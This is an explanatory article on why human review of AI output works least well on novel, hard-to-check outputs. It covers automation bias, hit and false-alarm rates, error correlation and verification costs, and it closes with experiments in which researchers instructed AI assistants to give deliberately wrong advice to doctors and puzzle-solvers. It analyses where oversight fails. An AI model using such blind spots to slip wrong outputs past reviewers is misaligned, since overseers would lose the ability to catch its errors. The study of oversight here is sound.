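# Why human review of AI output works least where the output is most valuable

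## What human review of AI output is and how it is measured

In human review of AI output, a person accepts, changes or rejects what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. Radiologists review the areas that software marks as suspicious on X-ray images, programmers review code that language models write, and doctors review automated warnings about the drugs they prescribe. Organisations rely on review as a safeguard, and some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses. How well review works depends on how well reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers in aviation and industrial control studied versions of this problem decades before language models existed.

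A case from a Swedish breast-screening trial shows why reviewing AI output is difficult. Two radiologists read the mammogram of a 55-year-old woman and neither flagged it, but the trial's AI software did. The case went to a consensus discussion, the second-stage decision that other screening programmes call arbitration. The radiologists there recalled the woman for further examination, and the reason to do so was the software's mark, which went against both earlier readings. She had a 9-millimetre invasive tumour in her left breast, and the cancer had reached a lymph node, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*.

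Screening software also marks healthy tissue, so the radiologists could not accept every mark. But if they had judged the mark by whether it matched what two colleagues had seen, they would have rejected it. The question is whether human review generally works least well where an AI output differs most from the reviewer's own view, which is also where a correct output is most valuable.

### Review, novelty, checkability and added value

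Review is the part of what policy documents call human oversight that deals with single outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and includes watching for a decline in performance over weeks, retraining the system and enforcing contracts. The minimum aim of review is to catch errors. A more demanding aim is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which the person stops bad outputs and lets good ones through well enough that the pair does better than either would alone.

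*Novelty* here means how far an output differs from what its reviewer would have produced or expected. It has little to do with whether the output is new to the world. A warning about a drug interaction may be in every pharmacology handbook and still be new to the surgeon who reads it. An AI summary of a meeting contains sentences nobody has written before, but it will hardly surprise anyone who attended. The Swedish woman's tumour was new to the two people who had read her image, though nothing about it was new to medicine. A different reader might have seen it at once, and the software's mark would have had no novelty for that reader.

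*Checkability* is how reliably and easily someone can establish that an output is right without relying on the AI's own assurance. A novel output may be easy to check. If a program reports two factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, even without understanding how the program found them. A mark on a mammogram is harder to check, because although a biopsy can settle the matter, the patient must be called back for the procedure and spend some days in fear. A forecast for the next decade can't be checked until the decade is over.

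*Added value* is how much an output improves on what the person would have done without it. To establish that baseline, many experiments ask for the person's own answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this procedure. The first answer also gives a rough measure of novelty, because it records what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice. However, someone who has just committed to an answer may defend their view more strongly than a reviewer who sees the AI's output without answering first, as most reviewers at work do.

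### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

Review can fail by approving a wrong output (wrong acceptance) or by dismissing a correct one (wrong rejection). If the Swedish radiologists had let the woman go, that would have been a wrong rejection.

A hospital in Nevada came close to the opposite failure, as Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts. Adam Hart, a nurse, was attending to an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI system raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospital protocol then required intravenous fluids. Hart refused to give them because he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing and that the fluid might end up in her lungs. A physician ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. If Hart was right about the danger, giving the fluids would have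 been a wrong acceptance. Unlike the Swedish radiologists, who had only the absence of a finding to go on, Hart knew something specific that contradicted the order.

Much of the research literature calls these failures over-reliance and under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how researchers measure them and warn against simply counting how often people agree with the AI. A reviewer who approves 95% of outputs may be approving them without checking, or may be working with a system that is right 95% of the time. To tell which, researchers have to look at cases where the person and the AI differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* therefore measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. Each measure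 is a share of the relevant cases, so a perfect reviewer scores 1 on both.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers skip this step and compare only the joint result of person and AI with the person's result alone. That comparison shows whether the AI helped, but not whether the reviewer failed to use much of the help available.

"Wrong acceptance" means that the reviewer accepted an incorrect AI output, and "wrong rejection" means that the reviewer rejected a correct one. Which error is more dangerous depends on the task. In cancer screening, the AI output is often an alarm, so accepting a wrong one means recalling a healthy woman, while rejecting a correct one means missing a cancer. With computer code, accepting a wrong output lets a fault into the program, while rejecting a correct one wastes good work.

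### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe a reviewer's performance. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong.

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer catches 5 of the 10 errors but also rejects 9 of the 90 correct outputs, so most of the 14 rejections are mistakes. The 86 accepted outputs still contain 5 errors, or about 6%, down from 10% before review.

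If a study reported only the hit rate, this reviewer would score the same as someone who tosses a coin for every output, since the coin also catches 5 errors in 10. Someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The table compares these invented reviewers and adds one who is no better than the first at telling right from wrong but objects more readily.

| Invented reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught (of 10) | Correct outputs rejected (of 90) |
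|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 50% | 10% | 5 | 9 |
| Same skill, more suspicious | 80% | 33% | 8 | 30 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 5 | 45 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 10 | 90 |

"Same skill" has an exact meaning in signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the problem of spotting faint signals in noise. In 1985 the cognitive engineer David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, suggested using it for people who filter the output of machines. The theory splits performance into sensitivity, which is the ability to tell correct from incorrect outputs, and a response criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before rejecting one. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

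sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

For the first reviewer, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.28. For the suspicious reviewer, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.33) is −0.44, so d′ is again 1.28. Only the criterion differs, at 0.64 for the first reviewer and −0.20 for the second. A training course that raised the hit rate from 50% to 80% by making reviewers more suspicious in this way would look successful to anyone who counted only caught errors, but the reviewers would be no better at telling errors from correct output.

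Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that supervise other AI models, weights the miss rate and the false-alarm rate by the harm from each and adds the results. The same calculation works for human reviewers. Compared with no review, the first reviewer prevents 5 errors but rejects 9 good outputs, which is a gain only if a missed error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Moving from the first reviewer to the suspicious one prevents 3 more errors but rejects 21 more good outputs, so the change is a gain only if a missed error does more than 7 times as much harm.

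The same reviewer is also less useful when the AI system is more accurate. If only 1 output in 100 is wrong, the first reviewer catches an average of half an error in every 100 outputs and rejects about 10 correct ones. Review is then worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 20 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

These calculations assume that all correct outputs are equally valuable, which may hide how much value a reviewer discards. If the reviewer wrongly rejects nine of 90 correct outputs at random, the loss is modest. But if those nine are the ones the reviewer would never have thought of, most of the value the AI added is lost, even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%.

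### Automation bias

The best-known explanation for wrong acceptance is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The concept comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA's Ames Research Center to study what happened as computers took over tasks such as planning fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues studied pilots in cockpits with computer displays and traced the errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

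*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In one of Skitka's experiments, students doing a simulated flight task had an automated aid that failed to flag 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. They knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges never did. Because the correct answer was always on the screen, the experiment measured whether people looked at it and could not measure what they do when looking would not help.

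The concept moved into medicine along with the software. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an omission error means missing a dangerous prescription because the system raised no alert, and a commission error means acting on a false alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies both terms to psychologists who use AI in diagnosis, and describes both errors as an improper transfer of responsibility from clinical judgement to software.

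A related term, complacency, means poor monitoring of a machine when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) combines complacency and automation bias in one model. Wrong rejection has its own causes, such as alert fatigue. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 paper on nursing, illustrates alert fatigue with a nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts and dismisses the next one by reflex. It illustrates automation bias with a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system has flagged nothing. One hospital can have both problems.

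Wrong acceptance is an outcome, and automation bias is only one of its causes. A reviewer may search hard, weigh all the available evidence and still approve a wrong output because none of that evidence reveals the error, in which case telling the reviewer to be more vigilant would not help.

### Responsibility without authority

Reviewers also need the power to act on their doubts. Woods centered the 1985 paper on an imagined "computer consultant", a program that has its user collect data and then gives a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the program, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Woods saw a danger that people would fall into one of two habits. Some would always reject the solution, on whatever grounds for distrust they could find or invent. Others would stop deciding, because the consequences of wrongly overruling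 the machine would be too serious for them. Woods called this the responsibility/authority double-bind, in which a person remains responsible after practical authority has passed to the machine. When people refer a problem to a human specialist, they usually hand over both responsibility and authority.

Hart's evening in the emergency department followed this pattern. He had to defy a direct instruction from the charge nurse to act on what he had seen, and the treatment changed only because a physician happened to overhear the argument and stepped in.

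*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things that an effective overseer needs: causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the case), self-control (being in a state to act on their own judgement) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Hart had the knowledge but very little power, while the Swedish radiologists had full power to recall or dismiss but did not know whether the mark was right.

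Generative AI makes the knowledge harder to get. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, applies Woods's argument to it in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay republished by the Kansas Press Association. The person checking a generated report does not know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it might look like, and has no obvious point at which to stop looking. Woods had already considered the obvious remedy of having users solve the problem themselves and compare answers. This duplicates the machine's work, and when the answers differ, the user still has to find out which one is wrong.

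### What each kind of study can show

In experiments with planted errors, researchers insert the mistakes themselves, so they know the right answers and can measure both rates, but 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Breast-screening studies observe specialists, but researchers learn only later whether a reading was right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used 39 months of follow-up, long enough for overlooked cancers to surface, and so could count both right and wrong overrulings of the AI. However, its readers worked on old images, and their decisions did not affect any patient's care. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats such simulated reading as a source of hypotheses and gives more weight to randomised and prospective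 studies with a proper comparison. Code-review records capture ordinary work on a large scale, but people rarely test whether a rejected change was right. Judgments of research ideas can often be compared only with other experts' opinions, except where an experiment or a proof checker can decide.

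## The theory: what a reviewer's own knowledge can and cannot check

A reviewer with no outside test can only compare the AI's answer with what they already believe. For example, suppose that on 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right on 90 and the reviewer, working alone, is right on 80. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. Then both are right on 72 cases, only the AI is right on 18, only the reviewer is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2.

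When there are only two possible answers, the reviewer and the AI agree whenever both are wrong, as well as when both are right. They therefore agree on 74 cases and disagree on 26. A reviewer who overrules the AI at every disagreement ends up with their own answers, 80 of them correct, while one who approves everything finishes with 90 correct. The AI is wrong in 8 of the disagreements and right in 18, so to get above 90 the reviewer has to correct more of its errors than they overturn of its correct answers. Judging every disagreement correctly would give 98 correct, and tossing a coin at each one would give 85 on average.

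In this example, the AI adds value only in those 18 cases, because the reviewer would have reached the AI's other 72 correct answers unaided. But the 18 look the same to the reviewer as the 8 errors they could catch, since in all 26 they believe the AI's answer is false. The AI is right in 69% of these disagreements. To overrule it with good reason, the reviewer needs evidence from the case itself that is more than 2.25 times (18 ÷ 8) as likely to turn up when the reviewer is right as when the AI is. The dialysis catheter gave Hart, the nurse in Nevada, evidence of this kind, while the Swedish radiologists' blank readings showed only that they disagreed with the AI.

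Real reviewers are poor at judging who is right when they disagree with an AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. In every 100 cases, people's first answers conflicted with a correct AI answer about 21 times and with a wrong one about 13 times. When the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 34% of these disagreements. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. They therefore got 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements right, while always taking the AI's answer would have got 21 right.

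People in these studies could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they followed 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that this ability was too weak, and that people also relied on the AI's advice too little overall. They also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. This person would have sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, so people could often find the correct answer even when the first person had not. However, people had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them less willing to change it.

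### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

It is generous to assume that the reviewer and the model make errors independently. A blurred image is hard for both, and a model that learned from human writing may have picked up human misconceptions. The table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 80% but lets the errors coincide more often.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
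|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 76 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 14 |
| Only the reviewer right | 8 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Disagreements | 26 | 18 |
| Correct if the reviewer overrules every disagreement | 80 | 80 |
| Correct if the reviewer approves everything | 90 | 90 |
| Correct with perfect sorting | 98 | 94 |

The reviewer is as good at the task as before, but six of the AI's ten errors now pass unnoticed instead of two, because the reviewer would have made them too. If the reviewer overrules every disagreement, the hit rate falls from 80% to 40%, while the false-alarm rate falls only from 20% to 16%. Sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) drops from 1.68 to 0.76. A test of the reviewer's own accuracy would not detect this drop, because how well someone catches an AI's errors depends on which errors the AI makes.

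The work would also feel more reassuring because the reviewer would have fewer disagreements to deal with, but 7% of the answers they and the AI agree on would be wrong, up from 3%. In the extreme case, the reviewer is wrong on all ten of the AI's errors, so the AI is right in every disagreement and overruling it can only do harm.

The figures from Berger and colleagues suggest a milder version of this pattern. The AI was wrong in about 23 of 100 cases, and people's first answers differed from its answers in 13 of those 23, so people shared about 10 of its errors. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have shared about 7.

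### The net value of review

Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally bad and the reviewer's time as free. A fuller account of what review is worth, per output, is

net value = e × H × L − (1 − e) × F × G − c.

Here e is the AI's error rate, H is the reviewer's hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. L is the loss avoided by stopping a wrong output, meaning the harm it would have done minus any harm that remains after the reviewer's correction. G is the gain lost by rejecting a correct output, meaning the difference in value between the AI's output and whatever replaces it. c accounts for the reviewer's time and any delay, and it applies to every output, right or wrong.

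In the example with independent errors, a reviewer who overrules every disagreement has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If L and G are each worth one correct answer and c is zero, the net value per case is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.10, which matches the drop from 90 correct answers per 100 to 80. A more discerning reviewer, who overrules 6 of the 8 wrong answers and only 3 of the 18 right ones, gains 3 correct answers per 100 cases. Whether that gain justifies 100 reviews depends on c.

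Others have reached similar rules from practical problems. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads entries from financial documents. If an entry has a probability q of being correct, a reviewed entry still has a probability r of being wrong, a review costs c and an error costs L, then review is worthwhile only when q is below 1 − r − c/L. Suppose a review costs 1% as much as an error. If the reviewer leaves 3% of entries wrong, an entry is worth reviewing when it is less than 96% likely to be correct. If the reviewer leaves 10% wrong, that limit drops to 89%. So the worse a reviewer is at checking a kind of output, the more doubtful that output has to be before review is worthwhile.

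If a check always shows whether there is an error, H is 1 and F is 0, so whether to check depends only on the error rate, the time checking takes and the time lost to a missed error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a task in which checking all nine lines of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so a full check saves time on average when the error rate is above 4.5%. AI reviewers given these figures checked either everything or nothing in almost every run and switched close to the break-even point, though people may behave differently.

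Whether a review is worth the time also depends on how much other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which every minute spent on one AI output delays the tasks behind it. As the queue grows, an output must be riskier to be worth checking, so more drafts go through without review.

An average false-alarm rate can hide most of the damage from wrong rejections. Suppose that, of 90 correct outputs, the reviewer would have produced 80 anyway, so each saves only a little time and is worth 1 unit. The other 10 would never have occurred to the reviewer and are worth 20 units each. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the familiar outputs and half of the novel ones, that makes nine wrong rejections, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Applying that rate to the total value of 280 units suggests a loss of 28 units, but the actual loss is 104, because five of the nine rejected outputs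 are novel ones.

### When a person and an AI can beat both members of the pair

The 100-case example uses one accuracy figure for each party, but people and AI systems do better on some kinds of case than on others. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into kinds on which each party has a fixed average error. They assume that the pair's error on each kind depends only on the two separate errors, and lies somewhere between them. They then prove that the pair cannot beat both of its members under any of these conditions:

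- each party's error is the same on every kind of case;
- one party is at least as good as the other on every kind;
- the person gives the AI's answer the same weight on every kind.

In their example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease and is off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. On the first half of the records, the doctor is off by 1.15 and the algorithm by 0.2. On the second half, the doctor is off by 0.35 and the algorithm by 0.8. If the doctor gives their own view a quarter of the weight on the first half and three quarters on the second, the average error falls to 0.45, lower than either alone. In another version, the doctor's and algorithm's strengths differ less, and the doctor gives more weight to their own view where it is weaker. The average error is then 0.79, worse than either alone.

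Donahue and colleagues show how much discernment a person needs for the pair to beat an AI that is better on average. The gap between the two average errors, multiplied by the average weight the person gives their own view, must be smaller than the covariance between that weight and the amount by which the AI's error exceeds the person's on each kind of case. For the successful doctor, the product is 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175, so the pair improves on the algorithm alone by the difference, 0.05. A gain is possible even when both parties find the same cases hard. In another example, both do worse on the same half of the records, and the pair still reaches 0.45. But the reviewer must know on which cases they are the better judge, and an output unlike anything they have seen gives them little to base that on.

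Letting the more confident party decide is not always a safe substitute for this knowledge. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no tasks in which both parties are calibrated, so that of the cases a party rates 80% likely to be "yes", 80% are. They assume that nobody knows how the two parties' errors are related. They prove that any fixed rule for combining the two probabilities into one answer then does worse than the weaker party in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

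A reviewer's confidence may be accurate across all cases but badly off on the cases where the AI disagrees. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of their answer on each of 100 cases and is wrong on 5. If the AI disagrees on exactly those 5, the reviewer is wrong every time they overrule it, even though their 95% confidence was accurate overall. The theorem shows that a rule can fail, not that it usually will. It does not apply when someone has records of the reviewer's and the AI's past answers and the outcomes.

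Peng and colleagues find one exception, which is that a reviewer can safely overrule the AI when completely certain. One workable arrangement is therefore to let the AI decide and have the person correct only obvious mistakes. Such a reviewer catches only the errors that they already know enough to rule out.

### Shared evidence and unknown quality

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models evidence about an unknown quantity as a pool of independent cues. The person and the AI each have some of these cues and average their own to reach an answer. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, so at λ = 1 the AI has no information that is new to the person.

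The person in this model treats the AI's answer as independent evidence and so counts the shared cues twice. In the paper's example, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, and a patient flagged by both independently has an 83% chance. If both flags come from the same smudge on a scan, the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who takes the AI's flag as confirmation will believe it is 83%.

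When the overlap λ is below one half, the AI's answer always improves the person's decision, even with double-counting. Above one half, the answer makes the decision worse unless the AI's precision (the inverse of the variance of its errors) exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), where τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand and τ_H is that of the person's own evidence. With τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1 and an overlap of 0.67, the assisted person does best only when the AI's precision is between about 0.68 and 1.10. Below that range the person should work alone, and above it the AI should. Once the overlap reaches 0.75, the assisted person is never the best option, whatever the AI's precision.

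This result runs against the idea that novelty makes review harder, since here the AI helps most when its information is new. But Amin and colleagues assume that the person knows how accurate the AI is and weights its answer accordingly, and a reviewer rarely knows this for an unfamiliar kind of output. They also assume bell-shaped errors and a penalty that grows with the square of the error.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) drops the assumption that the AI's accuracy is known. The person in its model knows their own accuracy and how the AI's answers relate to their own, but not how well the AI's answers track the truth. Scientists are often in this position, because a language model can forecast the results of any number of experiments, but running them is expensive. The paper isolates the part of the AI's answer that the person's own answer does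 not predict, which is close to a mathematical definition of novelty. This part is useful whenever it carries any information about the truth, provided the AI's accuracy is known. Otherwise, the person needs some guarantee that it points towards the truth and not away from it.

Negatively correlated errors provide that guarantee, as long as the AI's answers track the truth to at least some minimum degree. Errors are negatively correlated when the AI tends to guess too high where the person guesses too low. Uncorrelated errors are enough as well. With positively correlated errors, a safe way to use the AI exists only if

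γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's answers that is noise),

where γ is the largest error covariance the person considers possible and δ the smallest covariance between the AI's answers and the truth. The better the expert, the smaller the noise share, and the less shared error the condition allows. Failing the condition does not make the AI useless. It means that no way of using its answers is sure to help across every level of AI quality the person considers possible. The basic model assumes bell-shaped errors, but Byun and Wilder show that the result for negatively correlated errors also holds more generally.

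They then measured how closely people's errors matched those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some shared error in forecasting is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone is wrong in the same direction. Telling the models to reason differently from people made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, and the improvement there was small.

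### What people can afford to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from the price of checking. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ verifier's experience.

A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Experts can check work sooner because they can anticipate an outcome without waiting for it, but they also charge more.

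The paper defines the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI agents can do for less than a human wage, minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. Tasks that are cheap to automate fall in the "safe industrial zone" if people can afford to verify them, and in the "runaway risk zone" if they can't. Work that is still expensive to automate is called "artisan" if people can verify it and "tacit" if they can't. The gap widens because computing power grows much faster than human experience, and because automating junior work removes the practice people need to become expert reviewers.

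Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They also count waiting for an outcome as part of the cost of checking, which suits investments better than tasks an expert can judge on the spot. The model predicts the direction of change but does not estimate how large the gap is today. Early adoption does fit the model. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that companies have mostly used AI for work they can check quickly, such as summaries, images and code.

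*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models what happens when checking takes too much effort. Readers of an AI summary then either ignore it or trust it without checking. Everyone who trusts it makes the same error, so their agreement is no evidence that the summary is right.

An output's novelty is different from how hard it is to check. A routine tax return may contain a mistake that no one finds until an audit years later, while a reviewer can test a surprising solution to an equation in a minute.

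### Checking is often easier than producing

People can check many things they could never have produced, so review does not necessarily get worse as outputs become more novel. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of secret keys, which take a split second to test but are practically impossible to find by search. Differential equations are a less extreme example. The methods students learn for solving them can look like guesswork, but a solution is easy to check by substituting it into the equation.

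*The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this asymmetry between producing and checking an answer to two older ideas. Psychologists distinguish recognising something from recalling it, as when someone can't remember a name but knows it on hearing it. Computer scientists ask whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is the unsolved P versus NP question. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains the asymmetry intuitively: producing an answer means searching through a huge number of candidates, while checking means looking at one. It adds that where no exact test exists, using a checker's judgement to choose outputs raises their average quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct.

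*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested the idea on AI models solving very difficult mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, the models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps. That is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would judge correctly as often as it had solved correctly. Similarly, the reviewer who approves everything in the 100-case example is right in 90 cases, the same number as the AI.

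Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that this can happen when many answers are correct and the one being judged is a borderline case. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but someone who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check is easy if the factors are supplied, so how easily a reviewer can check an output depends partly on what comes with it.

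A reviewer can confirm that a program has a particular security hole by exploiting it, but to confirm that it has none, they must rule out every possible attack. Approving work often means making the second kind of claim, that nothing important is wrong. Alignment researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to whether checking solutions is generally easy, and guesses that Christiano thinks it is. There are real examples on both sides, so how easy checking is has to be judged separately for each task.

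### Novelty and checkability as separate dimensions

Since an output can be surprising and easy to check, or familiar and hard to check, novelty and checkability give four combinations.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the reviewer** | An invoice total that software has copied into a form. Review works, and the main benefit is saved time. | A ten-year forecast that matches the reviewer's own. The reviewer approves it, along with any error they share with the AI. |
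| **Novel to the reviewer** | An unexpected solution to an equation. Review works even though the reviewer could not have found the answer. | A mark on a mammogram where the reader sees nothing. The reviewer's own view is a poor guide, and a correct output is worth the most. |

The last of these combinations is the only one in which review works least well where the output is most valuable, and only if three conditions hold. First, the reviewer must be judging the output mainly by whether it fits what they already believe, because no independent check is practical. Second, they must be unable to tell which disagreements they are likely to be right about. Third, the output must be valuable because it contains things the reviewer would not have thought of.

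That last condition often fails, because much of AI's value lies in doing familiar work faster. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool is worth using even if people review every output, so long as checking takes much less effort than producing, as when software extracts entries from documents. Where checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision, full review uses up the savings.

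The boundaries between the combinations can move. A biopsy settles what a hard-to-check mark is, and a machine-checked proof settles a mathematical claim that no reviewer could follow. The cost of a decisive check therefore matters a great deal when deciding which cases to send to a person. "Hard to check" also covers several different problems, which is why *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A bigger budget helps when an output is merely expensive to check, but not when nobody knows what a correct answer would look like.

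When human ratings are the reward in training, the same limit affects what a model learns, because training favours whatever the raters can recognise as good. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. When this judge picked the best of 4,096 candidates, it achieved half the improvement that a perfect judge would have.

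## Experiments that give people wrong AI advice

If reviewers can catch only the errors they know enough to rule out, they should miss wrong AI advice most often on questions they could not have answered alone. To test this, researchers need to control when the AI is wrong, and several teams have done so by writing the errors themselves.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included training in how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other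 half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and doctors given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

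These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The averages may also cover all six cases, three of which came with sound advice in both groups. If so, the loss on the three flawed cases was closer to 28 points than 14.

However, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, and no group worked without AI. The 14-point difference therefore combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the training, so the trial also doesn't show that it was useless. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

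Qazi and colleagues have since tested warning cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Whether a warning can help depends on why the doctors missed the errors. They may not have looked for any, or they may have looked and seen nothing wrong.

### Wrong answers to puzzles that anyone can check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that need very little knowledge. Their 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the tempting first answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. Anyone can rule this out with simple addition, because the bat would then cost 110 cents and the pair 120. The correct answer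 is 5 cents.

A chat assistant running on GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and people could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, which took place in a laboratory, the 121 people who worked without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. This gives a hit rate (wrong answers not followed) of 20.2% and a false-alarm rate (correct answers not followed) of 7.3%.

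Many of the people in that 80% would have got the puzzle wrong without the assistant, so they didn't give up a correct answer of their own. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random, so those with the assistant would presumably have solved about 45.8% of the puzzles without it. The assistant's wrong answers lowered that figure by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If the assistant made no difference when people ignored it, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which they consulted it, where it averaged about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

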